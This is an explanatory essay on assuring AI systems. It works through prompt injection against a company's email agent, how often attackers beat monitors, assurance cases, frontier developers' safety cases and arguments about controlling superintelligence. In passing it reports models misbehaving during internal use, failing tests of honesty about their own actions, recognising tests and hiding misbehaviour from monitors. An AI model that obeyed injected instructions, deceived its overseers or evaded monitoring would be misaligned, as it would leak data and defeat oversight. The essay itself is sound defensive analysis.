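In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that this comparison is misleading. ADS's *NCSC warns mistaking AI vulnerability could lead to large-scale breaches* (2025) reports the agency's view that developers may never be able to fully mitigate prompt injection the way they can SQL injection, because language models do not reliably distinguish instructions from data. TechRadar's *Prompt injection attacks might 'never be properly mitigated' UK NCSC warns* attributes the assessment to the agency's technical director for platforms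 research. It is a tentative expert judgement about how language models work, not a proof of impossibility. A model with a different design might separate instructions from data properly.

Most importantly for the company, prompt injection can defeat several measures at once. Suppose the company adds a second language model to check the agent's outgoing mail. If the agent's reply quotes the invoice, the checker also reads the hidden instruction and may obey it, especially if it is a copy of the agent's model. A filter that only compares words can't follow instructions, so it is less likely to fail on the same message.

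NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* describes language models as "inherently confusable" and advises designers to rely more on safeguards that do not use a language model and that constrain what the system can do. Designers should assume that a successful attacker can do whatever the agent's tools allow. If the agent can read every contract and write to any address, then in the worst case an attacker can do both.

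### Repeated attempts

Attackers can also try again. Suppose each attempt has a 0.1 per cent chance of success and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 63%.

Now suppose that each attempt also has a 5 per cent chance of being caught, and that the company then ends the series for good. An attempt brings the series to an end, by success or by detection, with probability 1 − 0.999 × 0.95 = 0.05095. The chance that the attacker ever succeeds is therefore

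0.001 / 0.05095 ≈ 2%.

The series lasts about 20 attempts on average, so the attacker rarely gets near 1,000. Here, a monitor that misses 95 per cent of attempts still cuts the attacker's chance of success by a factor of more than 30.

That result holds only if detection ends the series of attempts. If the attacker can open a new email account and start again 50 times, the chance of at least one success rises back to about 63 per cent. The result also depends on staff acting on alerts, which OpenAI's staff at first failed to do in the summer of 2026. If staff act on only one alert in five, the effective detection rate is 1 per cent, and the attacker succeeds about 9 per cent of the time.

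The calculation also uses the same chance of detection for every attempt. A careful attacker would choose methods that are harder to detect. If these lower the chance of detection to 0.1 per cent per attempt, the chance of success within 1,000 attempts is about 43 per cent. An attacker who learns from failures would do better still, because the chance of success would rise with each attempt.

Although dependence between measures usually hurts the defender, dependence between attempts can help. The figure of 0.1 per cent might mean that one gate in 1,000 has a flaw and the rest have none. Someone who attacks the same gate 1,000 times then still has a 0.1 per cent chance of success, because every attack on a sound gate fails. The company would need to know which interpretation is right, and it cannot learn this from a single success rate averaged over many tests.

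### Limiting what a failure can do

The company can also reduce the damage a leak would cause. It can do this without recognising an attack, so it matters less if a particular message is hard to detect.

The surest method is to remove the hazard, for example by keeping price limits and old contracts that nobody asks about out of the agent's folder. The agent then can't reveal them, however an attacker words the request. This takes little effort, but companies tend to neglect it because giving an agent a whole folder is easier than deciding what it needs.

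Where the company can't remove the hazard, it can apply least privilege, the rule that each program gets only the access its job requires. It could split the agent into one that reads and answers suppliers' mail without access to contracts, and another that reads the contracts and talks only to staff. A hidden instruction in an invoice would then reach an agent that has no secrets to reveal. This fails if an employee pastes the invoice into a question for the second agent and then forwards its answer to the supplier, so the split makes an attack harder but not impossible. It also prevents the first agent from answering suppliers' questions about contract terms, which is part of what the company bought the agent to do.

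Actions that people can reverse are safer than actions they can't. The company could hold outgoing mail for half an hour so that a late alert can still stop a message. A leaked password does less lasting harm if staff can replace it quickly, and a leaked price limit stops mattering when the negotiation ends. Still, reversibility protects the company's files against deletion or alteration better than it protects their secrecy, because staff can restore a deleted file from a backup but can't make its contents secret again once someone has read them.

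### Deciding when to stop

A company can always add another control measure, so it needs a rule for when it has done enough. British safety law requires employers to reduce many risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). In a 1949 case about a death in a coal mine, the Court of Appeal explained that an employer may leave out a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. Regulators also treat some risks as too high to accept, whatever it would cost to reduce them, and others as so low that further spending is rarely necessary.

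The law concerns people's safety, but the company can apply the same reasoning to its contracts. Suppose a leak would cost $2 million and has a 5 per cent chance of happening this year, an expected loss of $100,000. A better monitor would reduce the chance to 2 per cent and save $60,000 on average. If the monitor costs $90,000, it fails an ordinary cost-benefit test, but its cost is only one and a half times the benefit. That is hardly grossly disproportionate, so the company should buy it. A further measure that costs $200,000 and reduces the chance from 2 to 1.8 per cent saves $4,000 on average. Its cost is 50 times the benefit, so the company can reasonably stop there.

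These decisions depend on accurate probabilities. If the company calculated its 2 per cent by multiplying the failure rates of measures that share a weakness, the true figure could be far higher, and the company may have stopped adding measures too early. Rushby mentions a companion principle, "As Confident As Reasonably Practicable", which applies the same test to evidence. The company might do better to spend $20,000 on testing its filter and monitor together than on a third measure when nobody understands how it relates to the other two.

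### When better controls lead to riskier use

People may respond to a safer system by taking more risk with it. Researchers have argued since the 1970s about whether drivers with seat belts drive less carefully. Knight and Leveson report similar thinking about N-version programming, in which separately written versions of a program vote on the output. Some proposals accepted less reliable versions because the vote would make up for it, and one suggestion was that companies could buy the versions by mail order from hobbyists. If the versions share mistakes, each one is less reliable and the vote does not compensate as expected.

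The company will face the same temptation. Suppose its agent sends 200 messages a day and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking something, so there is a leak every 50 days on average. A new filter cuts the chance to 1 in 100,000, which encourages managers to let the agent send 2,000 messages a day, and the average returns to one leak every 50 days. If they also let the agent handle contracts worth ten times as much, the expected loss is ten times what it was before they bought the filter.

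That may still be a sensible choice, because the agent now does ten times as much work on more valuable business. But the managers approved the filter assuming 200 messages a day about minor contracts, so they need to reassess the risk before they expand the agent's work.

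## Arguing that an AI system is safe enough

By now the company has a proof about its kernel, test results for its agent, and control measures that it has tested together. Its managers still have to decide whether the agent may write to suppliers, and no single piece of this evidence is enough to decide that. An assurance case combines the evidence into one argument, and writing it down helps the managers see what they are accepting without evidence.

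### A case for a three-month trial

Suppose the company plans a 90-day trial in which the agent will send 2,000 messages a day, or 180,000 in all. The top claim is that the agent has a less than 2 per cent chance of disclosing contract contents to an outsider during the trial.

Staff first replay 3,000 old requests with all mail diverted and find no contract contents in the replies. By the zero-failure rule, they can say with 95 per cent confidence that the agent attempts a disclosure, by mistake or otherwise, in fewer than one message in 1,000. None of the 30,000 attempted leaks in the joint test gets past both the filter and the monitor, so the two together miss fewer than one attempt in 10,000, again with 95 per cent confidence. A leak requires both an attempt and a miss, so the probability that any one message leaks is below

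0.001 × 0.0001 = 0.0000001,

or one in 10 million. Over 180,000 messages, the chance of a leak is at most 1.8 per cent.

This multiplication doesn't require the agent and the filter to fail independently, because the second figure is already a failure rate among attempted leaks. The result holds if the staff's attempts resemble the ones the agent would make. That is one of several assumptions, and a reviewer could object to every step.

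| Claim | Support | Counter-argument |
|---|---|---|
| The written definition of "disclosure" covers everything the company wants to protect | Lawyers and buyers reviewed it | If the agent refuses to discuss a penalty clause, the supplier learns that the clause exists |
| Every outgoing message passes through the filter and the monitor | The kernel proof, the permission settings, and a failed attempt to reach an outside website | An administrator may change the settings next month |
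| The agent attempts a disclosure in fewer than 1 message in 1,000 | 3,000 replayed requests | Last year's requests may contain no hidden instructions, and next month's may |
| The filter and the monitor together miss fewer than 1 attempt in 10,000 | 30,000 attempted leaks | The agent may word a leak in a way that the staff never thought of |
| The system in the trial is the one that staff tested | The company has postponed all updates | The model's supplier may change the model without notice |

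The company can answer some of these objections by changing the system. The agent could give the same refusal to every question about contract terms, whether or not a clause exists. A program could check every night that the permission settings match the approved ones. For the third and fourth rows, the company can only reduce the doubt, for instance by paying outsiders to write hidden instructions and attempted leaks.

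A new measure can bring a new hazard, which the case also has to cover. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a fire suppression system, which engineers add when they can't remove every source of ignition, but which can fail too. If the company holds outgoing mail for half an hour so that staff can stop a leak, it creates a queue of sensitive drafts that somebody could break into.

The objection in the last row applies generally to AI products. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note that many applications depend on a model that another firm maintains and may update outside the owner's control. They add that evaluators often have no stable standard of correct behaviour and so argue that a system is no worse than whatever it replaces. The company might argue that its agent leaks no more than the employees who used to write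 the emails, but it would need to know how often those employees leaked, and few companies have measured that.

### Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield and Rushby's *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024) sets the goal of "indefeasible confidence", which roughly means having reasons so thorough that no credible new information would overturn the conclusion. Their method, Assurance 2.0, involves examining a case from four perspectives: logical soundness, probabilistic assessment, dialectical examination and residual risks.

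A case is logically sound if its smaller claims together establish the top claim. The five claims in the table do not establish it, because none of them covers the shared calendar, so the case needs a sixth claim or a broader second claim. Probabilistic assessment estimates how strongly the evidence supports each claim. In a dialectical examination, people argue against the case, as in the right-hand column of the table. Any doubts that remain are residual risks, and someone with the authority to accept them has to decide whether they are tolerable.

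Indefeasibility is a demanding standard, although it does not require certainty that nothing will go wrong. The company could perhaps meet it for the second claim by combining the kernel proof with a nightly check of the settings. It could not meet it for the third, because a single invoice with a well-hidden instruction might change everyone's estimate of how often the agent attempts a disclosure.

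### Doubt about the argument itself

An assessor who calculates a probability of failure takes for granted that the calculation is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, write X for the failure and A for the argument's being sound. By the ordinary rules of probability,

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

The assessor's report supplies only P(X | A), the probability of failure if the argument is sound. The other terms are hard to estimate, but no probability exceeds 1, so in the worst case

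P(X) ≤ P(X | A) + P(not A).

Suppose an assurance case concludes that the chance of failure is one in a million, and we think there is a 1 per cent chance that the case contains a serious mistake. The chance of failure is then at most 0.010001, or about 1 per cent. Nearly all of this bound comes from the possible mistake, so a better calculation that reached one in a billion would barely change it.

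Ord and his co-authors use less pessimistic figures in their own example. A report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The report has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a one in 1,000 chance of happening. The overall probability is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

The formula also applies to claims of impossibility. A valid proof that the agent can't reach the network makes P(X | A) zero, but P(X) may still be above zero, because the proof may rest on a false assumption about the hardware.

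Flawed arguments are common enough to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. A check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found mistakes in about 11 per cent of statistical results, mostly from rounding and copying. A bug in a search routine in the standard Java libraries went unnoticed for nine years because it appeared only with very large lists.

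They suggest estimating P(A) by splitting an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations:

P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculations correct).

In the company's case, the theory is the statistics of repeated trials, and the model includes the assumption that next month's requests will resemble last year's. If the company is 99.9 per cent sure of the theory, 95 per cent sure of the model and 99 per cent sure of its arithmetic, then P(A) is about 94 per cent. The remaining 6 per cent is three times the 2 per cent in the top claim.

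When a report puts a risk as low as one in a billion, doubt about its argument pushes the estimate up, because almost any other figure is higher. For ordinary risks, Ord and his co-authors accept that doubt works in both directions, since a flawed argument may just as easily have overstated the risk.

A second argument can reduce the doubt if it does not share the first one's mistakes. Suppose engineers test the company's filter and also analyse its code, and the argument based on each has a 5 per cent chance of being unsound. If their flaws are independent, the chance that both are unsound is 1 in 400. But both would probably rely on the same definition of "disclosure", and a mistake in that definition would make both unsound.

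### How much confidence a strict claim needs

Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, reach the same kind of bound from an expert's judgement about a component. Suppose an expert believes with confidence 1 − x that the component's probability of failure on demand is below y. The least favourable reading is that the true figure is exactly y if the expert is right, and that the component fails every time if the expert is wrong. The probability of failure on a random demand is then at most

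(1 − x)y + x = x + y − xy.

Engineers sometimes build a case for a strict claim and then, to be safe, rely only on a weaker one. The formula gives the confidence this requires. To rely on a figure of one failure in 1,000 demands after making a case for one in 10,000, an expert must be 99.91 per cent confident in the stricter figure. To rely on one in 100,000, the expert would have to be more than 99.999 per cent confident in an even stricter figure. Bloomfield and colleagues think that experts are unlikely to claim that much confidence, and that nobody would believe them if they did.

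This arithmetic greatly weakens the company's own case. Each of its two statistical limits has 95 per cent confidence. If we treat that as a degree of belief, there is up to a 10 per cent chance that at least one limit is wrong. Combining this with the calculated 1.8 per cent gives a bound of nearly 12 per cent for the trial, six times the figure in the top claim. That bound does not account for any of the objections in the table.

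Doubt raises the estimated failure probability even without such a pessimistic reading. Bloomfield and his co-authors consider an expert who thinks a system most likely fails once in about 330 demands, but is only 67 per cent sure that it is better than one in 100. Because a failure probability can't go below zero but can be far higher than expected, the expert's average is about one in 100. They also asked 12 specialists to judge a safety function. Three had serious doubts and gave it a very high failure rate. The other nine were about 90 per cent confident that it was better than one in 100, but their judgements still implied an average failure probability of one in 100.

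They conclude that assessors should heavily discount a claim that relies mainly on expert judgement and on developers having followed a recommended process. They suggest reducing the claim by two safety integrity levels, which makes the claimed failure probability 100 times higher.

### Why the bound is often too pessimistic

The bound assumes that the system fails every time if the argument is wrong, but few real mistakes are that bad. If the agent attempts a disclosure in one message in 700 instead of one in 1,000, the company's limit is wrong, but the chance of a leak during the trial rises only to about 2.6 per cent.

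Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues show in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* how quickly successful operation lowers the probability of failure that an expert must assume. An expert who is 99 per cent confident that a component fails less than once in 2,000 demands must at first assume a probability of about one in 95 per demand, because the component might fail every time. After 50 demands without a failure, the figure improves to about one in 1,745. The first demand would have exposed a component that always fails, so the worst remaining possibility is one that fails perhaps once in 50 demands and happened to get through all of them.

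By the same method, a claim of one failure in a million demands, held with 1 per cent doubt, supports a figure of about one in 13,500 after 50 demands without a failure, and about 1.4 in a million after 10,000. The bound of 1 per cent therefore applies only to a system with no operating record, and quoting it for a system with a long record exaggerates the risk.

This reply works for doubts about the system but much less well for doubts about the evidence. Bishop and colleagues rely on the same conditions as the zero-failure rule, so if staff can't recognise reworded clauses, or the agent can detect when it is being tested, 10,000 apparently clean messages do little to reduce the doubt. Much of the uncertainty about language models is of this kind, so the pessimistic bound may be closer to the truth for a model than for a simple valve controller.

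The improved figures also apply to one demand at a time. Bishop and his co-authors warn against multiplying them to estimate the chance of surviving a long period, because a component with a hidden fault keeps that fault from one demand to the next.

British assessors dealt with this problem at the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the early 1990s. The software in the primary shutdown system was supposed to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands, but nuclear experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported this with enough confidence. A review of the whole plant found that one failure in 1,000 would be enough, partly because engineers could claim higher reliability for the simpler secondary system. This made the plant's safety case easier to believe, because it relied less on the most complicated component. Regulators accepted the revised figure, and extensive testing after the reactor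 was licensed supported it.

### Trusting the model or trusting its guards

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish two approaches to systems that contain AI. In the *trustworthiness* approach, engineers study the AI component itself and claim some confidence in how it behaves. In the *dependability* approach, they assume little or nothing about the component and surround it with simpler "guards" that keep the whole system safe. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a spectrum between the two and favour the dependability end.

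The first approach can't supply the near-complete understanding that conventional assurance requires. Developers train a network on examples and hope that if it handles those correctly, it will do the same for all similar cases. They usually can't explain why it should, or say exactly which cases are similar.

A case in July 2026 shows how this can undermine evidence from testing. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model trained for long tasks behaved in unwanted ways during limited internal use, and that existing tests had not captured these failures. OpenAI suspended access, built new tests from what it had learned, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. The new tests presumably catch those failures and others like them, but they provide much weaker evidence about failures nobody has seen yet.

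Self-driving cars show why guards are attractive. American drivers have slightly more than ten fatal accidents per billion miles. Bloomfield and Rushby report that a widely accepted target for self-driving cars is 100 or even 1,000 times better. The easier target is one fatal accident in 10 billion miles. By the zero-failure rule, a manufacturer would need about 30 billion test miles without a fatal accident to support it. A guard that brakes whenever the car gets too close to something is far simpler than the system that drives the car. Engineers can calculate stopping distances from well-understood physics and verify the program that does the calculation.

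But the guard is only as reliable as its data on where other vehicles are, which usually comes from a neural network that interprets camera images. If the network misses a truck, the guard will calculate that the road is clear, even though its physics is sound.

The company's mail filter has a similar problem with meaning. The eight-word filter is simple enough to verify but misses paraphrases, and the practical way to catch them is with another language model. The company would then need an assurance case for that model, which would be about as difficult as the one it had hoped to avoid.

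Bloomfield and Rushby propose several ways to rely less on AI perception. Designers can combine different kinds of perception, require a component to explain its outputs, or restrict the system to very narrow operating conditions. They can also arrange guards in levels, with each guard that uses AI guarded by a simpler one, down to conventional software that engineers can fully assure. The company could have a language model check the meaning of outgoing mail, followed by a plain program that allows only approved addresses and at most 20 messages a day to each. The plain program would not recognise a leak, but it would limit how much could get out and who could receive it.

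It is easier to argue that a system is safe when its operating conditions are defined. The central proposal of *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) is that developers define an *operational design domain*, a description of the conditions in which a system should behave properly. The idea comes from automated driving, where a manufacturer might restrict a car to motorways in daylight. Khlaaf argues that without such a description, a general-purpose model has too many possible uses for anyone to assess its risks adequately.

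Khlaaf also objects to equating safety with a system doing what its developers intended. Safety engineers ask what harm a system could do even when it works as intended. The company's agent could follow its instructions perfectly by answering every supplier fully and promptly, and in doing so reveal how badly the company needs a part.

The company can state its operating conditions on a page because the agent answers questions about contracts and writes to known suppliers. A developer that sells the underlying model to millions of customers cannot do this, so its safety argument is harder to make.

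### How frontier developers argue safety in 2026

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, typically use three kinds of argument in a safety case. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists them as *inability* (the model lacks the dangerous ability), *control* (safeguards would prevent harm even if the model has the ability) and *alignment* (the model is unlikely to attempt harm).

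An inability argument is the easiest to test, but it stops working as models improve. In August 2026 OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its forthcoming Astra model might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its own safety policy. OpenAI could then no longer argue that Astra was too weak to do serious damage, and had to rely on control and alignment. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI delayed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful results. One reason was to gather more evidence of alignment before the run, although such evidence would once have mattered mainly at release.

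OpenAI made this a general position on 28 September. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that "structured safety documentation should be required" before anyone continues a frontier reinforcement learning run, and that the documentation would ideally amount to a safety case. It calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges how hard it would be to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

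The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the accompanying guidelines. Developers should avoid rewarding models for cheating, have models attack the sandboxes to find gaps, and store records of agents' activity where nobody can alter them. They should also track whether models recognise tests, and set thresholds that block further progress. Automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, because a model rewarded for its reasoning may learn to hide misbehaviour from monitors.

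These are sensible practices, and several would address objections like those in the company's table. But a list of practices lacks a top claim and an explanation of why the practices are enough to establish it. An argument that a system is safe because its developer followed such a list is the kind that Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright recommend discounting by a factor of 100.

By November OpenAI had gone further. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. During training, when OpenAI is least sure of a model's alignment, it relies more on sandboxes and monitoring and gives the model no live internet access. Later the model has wider access, and the safety case depends more on its alignment. This later case is harder to support because it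 requires trust in the model itself.

OpenAI did act on such evidence at least once. In September it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had done worse than its predecessor in tests of honesty about its own actions and of staying within the limits of a task. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator thezvi praises the decision and says the safety-case proposal might not be enough but would be far better than current practice if OpenAI fully carried it out. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the cancellation part of the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. Cancelling it was therefore an easier test of OpenAI's process than cancelling a model that customers badly wanted but that had failed a safety review.

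Developers also publish risk reports on the dangers they have assessed in their models and the safeguards they use. An assessment can cover less than its title suggests. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, OpenAI assesses models it has released and, in some cases, internal models that might get around oversight. The September guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning. To find out whether a particular danger is covered, a reader has to check which document applies to which stage.

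### Who checks the argument

A safety case is more convincing if people who did not write it have tried to refute it. OpenAI says that its Safety Advisory Group may review its decisions and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Both bodies belong to the organisation whose model is under review. At Sizewell B, by contrast, the regulator had to accept the case before the reactor could operate.

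Specialists outside the AI companies have begun to examine how AI safety cases are built. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) draws on experience of safety cases in other industries and calls for rethinking the foundations of the AI versions. It defines a safety case as covering deployment "in a given context", which is difficult to do for a general-purpose model. Even with better methods, someone still has to check each developer's evidence, and outsiders have so far had more opportunity to assess published policies than completed safety cases.

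Stelling and colleagues made the most detailed assessment of those policies. They examined the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies, which are published accounts of how each company will identify and manage catastrophic risks. They scored each company on 65 weighted criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each of the 780 scores, they published the relevant quotations, their reasoning and suggestions for improvement so that others could check their judgement.

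Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34 per cent, and Cohere the lowest, 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it matched the best of the twelve companies on each criterion.

| Area | Median score | Score from matching the best company on every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
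| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governing risk decisions | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Risk treatment includes what Stelling and her co-authors call assurance processes, such as safety cases, which provide positive evidence of safety when security and restrictions on use are not enough. The researchers found measures against loss of control to be "vastly underdeveloped", with companies typically describing open research questions instead of safeguards. This is a serious gap for any company that wants to make a control or alignment argument, which requires existing safeguards and evidence that they work.

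Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept. Many used words such as "severe" without giving a measurable condition. If a framework doesn't state how much risk is acceptable, a reviewer can't show that a safety case has missed the target. The company's case for its agent set a limit of 2 per cent, so a reviewer could show that it failed because the evidence supported a limit no lower than 12 per cent.

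Phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" left many important decisions to the companies' discretion. Seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal auditors. California's law allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own framework, but Stelling and her co-authors say it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. Vague wording would presumably make a violation harder to prove.

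The scores measure written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it has written. The researchers checked mainly whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and they acknowledge that scoring involves judgement. They also suggest that low scores may be natural in a field much younger than aviation. The assessment came before OpenAI introduced safety cases in 2026, so it doesn't cover them.

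Even an excellent safety case from the model's developer would do little to support the company's top claim. Developers' frameworks concern catastrophes such as biological weapons and large cyberattacks, not leaked price limits. The developer also doesn't know which files are in the agent's folder, who the suppliers are or how the filter works. The company could use the developer's evidence for the claim about the model's behaviour, in the third row of its table, but it would have to support the other rows itself.

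## Whether an AI more capable than its overseers could be controlled

The company's staff can imagine many of the ways their agent might leak a contract, because they know the business at least as well as the agent does. They would not have that advantage over a superintelligence. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), some experts consider it implausible that people will lose control of AI, and others consider it likely. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues that nobody could control a superintelligence, whatever its design.

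### Yampolskiy's argument

In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) asks how people could stay safely in control of a superior intelligence while benefiting from it. He distinguishes four kinds of control by what a self-driving car does when its passenger says "Please stop the car!" Under *explicit* control, it stops at once, even in the middle of a highway. Under *implicit* control, it stops on the shoulder. Under *aligned* control, it guesses that the passenger wants a restroom and drives to the next rest stop. Under *delegated* control, it doesn't wait for an order and might stop at a gym because the passenger could benefit from a workout.

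For the company, controlling its agent means being able to keep the contracts from getting out and to switch the agent off. Yampolskiy expects more of control. He wants people to have the final say over everything a system does and to be able to set any of its values and abilities, even its IQ.

*Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs a later version of his argument from a podcast. Together, the two versions run roughly as follows:

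1. People control a superintelligence only if they have the final say over it and are also safe from it.
2. None of the four kinds of control guarantees both.
3. A guarantee would require people to predict, understand and verify what the system does, and mathematical results rule out doing this perfectly.
4. The system will keep learning, rewriting itself and meeting hostile people, so its safeguards must work without a mistake for a hundred years or more.
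5. One mistake could kill everyone, and nobody would get a second chance.
6. Partial safety is therefore not enough, and nobody can control a superintelligence.

His proof against explicit control is a paradox. Someone orders the AI to "Disobey!", and whether it obeys or disobeys, it violates the order. This shows that no system can carry out every order, but a safe system doesn't have to. The company's agent could reply that the order makes no sense and leave the contracts where they are. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021), a survey he co-wrote a year later, describes the proof as holding "under degenerate conditions" and adds that it applies equally to control over people, and even to self-control.

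He argues against delegated control on the grounds that a superintelligent adviser must have different values from ours, since its advice would otherwise be of little use. But a doctor can share her patient's wish for good health and still give useful advice, because she knows more medicine. He treats implicit and aligned control as compromises between the extremes. He accepts that a system with some autonomy "can still be very beneficial and present only a limited degree of risk", which is hard to reconcile with his conclusion.

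For the third premise, he collects limits from 13 fields, including voting theory, ethics and physics. Many of them rule out only perfection. For example, he argues that anyone who could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions could make the same decisions and so would be just as intelligent, which contradicts the definition of superintelligence. Brcic and Yampolskiy note that this doesn't rule out predictions that are imperfect but good enough. A beginner can't predict a chess champion's moves but can confidently predict the result of the game.

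Yampolskiy also relies on Rice's theorem. The usual reply is that designers can choose a system they can check, but he thinks this is unlikely. A leading machine-learning conference attracts about 10,000 people and its safety workshop about 100, so he estimates that safety-minded researchers have a 1 per cent chance of building the first AI with general human abilities. If they are ten times as productive as the rest, the chance rises to about 9 per cent. Conference attendance is weak evidence of who will build such a system, because a few large companies do most of the work on the most capable models. Even builders who care little about safety know how their system is built and can decide what to connect it to.

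### From "no guarantee" to "no control"

The argument depends on the claim that, where human extinction is possible, "there is no such thing as partial safety". Taken literally, this means cutting the chance of extinction from one in two to one in a million would achieve nothing. Yampolskiy doesn't seem to believe that, because he ends his paper by calling for more safety research on the grounds that people can make AI safer in proportion to their efforts.

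He may mean that the acceptable risk is extremely small and that nobody can show a superintelligence stays within that limit. That is a much better argument. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a school of thought that holds that switching on an unaligned superintelligence is irreversible, because nobody could ever regain control of it or change its goals. If so, developers could not learn from a failure and try again, so they would need far stronger evidence beforehand than testing normally provides. This conclusion about assurance gives people a reason not to switch the system on, but it does not settle whether control would fail if they did.

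Brcic and Yampolskiy draw the weaker conclusion that the impossibility results rule out 100 per cent guarantees but that "probabilistic guarantees are attainable". They leave open how strong a guarantee would be enough.

Yampolskiy often compares safe superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. The comparison is misleading, because conservation of energy rules out perpetual motion, but no known law makes a fatal mistake inevitable in every complex system. The premise in *Why They Disagree* that comes closest to such a law is that no complex software has ever stayed free of bugs indefinitely. That is probably true, but a safeguard only needs to be free of the bugs that would let the system escape, and it can be much smaller than the system it confines.

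When the host of the podcast The Great Simplification (2026) asked Yampolskiy about his estimate of a 99 per cent chance of extinction, he replied that the figure was just a way of saying that control is impossible. It should therefore not be read as a calculated probability.

He also says that anyone who claims control is possible has to prove it. That is a sensible rule for deciding whether to switch on a dangerous machine, but control could be possible even if no one has proved it.

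### Whether a controller must match what it controls

Yampolskiy finds further support in cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves and each other. The psychiatrist Ross Ashby, one of its founders, proposed a law of requisite variety. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an online introduction, states it as

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K.

V stands for variety, the number of different states something can be in, which we can measure in bits. D is the set of disturbances, R the set of responses available to the regulator, and E the set of results that the regulator is meant to keep steady. K is the variety that passive buffering absorbs, as a thick wall absorbs changes in the weather.

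Suppose the agent can send any of 1,024 messages (10 bits), staff can respond in eight ways (3 bits), and there is no buffering. At least 128 different results (7 bits) remain possible. To hold the result constant, staff would need 1,024 responses, one for each message. A superintelligence could presumably do far more things than its overseers have responses for, so the law seems to imply that they must fail to control it.

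Without buffering, the law of requisite variety assumes that two different disturbances lead to different results if they meet the same response. Unplugging the network cable breaks that assumption, because nothing leaves the building whichever of the 1,024 messages was sent. In the formula, K is then 10 bits, and the remaining variety can be zero even if staff never respond to anything. Another copy of *The Law of Requisite Variety* makes a similar point about bacteria, which can only change the rate of their random movements but can normally find food and avoid poison in a complicated environment.

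The second result is the good regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and Ashby published in 1970. Let S be the state of a system and R the regulator's response, which together determine the outcome. A regulator is optimal if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible. The theorem says that for the simplest optimal regulator,

R = h(S),

where h is a fixed rule that assigns one response to each state of the system. In this sense the regulator is a model of the system. Yampolskiy infers that people can't control a superintelligence because they can't model it.

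The theorem doesn't support this. The rule h may assign the same response to many states, or even to all of them. A permanently unplugged cable follows such a rule and contains no information about what the agent is thinking. Brcic and Yampolskiy also point out that the theorem covers optimal regulators, and a regulator can be good enough without being optimal.

So overseers don't have to match everything a system can do if they can restrict it first. A later result by Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd, which Yampolskiy quotes, explicitly allows for this. A controller can reduce a system's uncertainty by at most the amount it could achieve without any information, plus one bit for each bit of information it gathers about the system. Restrictions that people impose in advance count toward the reduction that needs no information.

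Ashby pointed out that a regulator that learns about disturbances only from its own errors can never be perfect, because without errors it would receive no information. If the company improves its filter only after someone reports a leak, it will always need more leaks to improve it further. It can avoid this by inspecting messages before they go out, if it can recognise a leak.

A superintelligence that could only output mathematical proofs, for a small program to check, might still outperform every mathematician, so Yampolskiy's claim that "unrestricted intelligence can't be controlled and restricted intelligence can't outperform" is too general. Restriction works less well when nobody can easily check the output. In the 2026 interview, he contrasts a program that books flights, where a tester can check that no flight leaves after the traveller needs to arrive, with a system that invents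 new physics, where nobody knows how to check that an invention is harmless. People who want that kind of help from a superintelligence would have to allow outputs they can't fully judge.

### Whether a lasting risk must end in failure

Yampolskiy also holds that every security system will fail if we wait long enough. He is right if the chance of failure is the same every year. With a yearly risk of 1 per cent, the chance that a system lasts n years without failing is 0.99^n, which is 37 per cent for a century and less than 1 per cent for 500 years.

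The result is very different if the risk falls fast enough. Suppose it is 1 per cent in the first year and halves every year after that. The yearly risks add up to

1% + 0.5% + 0.25% + … = 2%,

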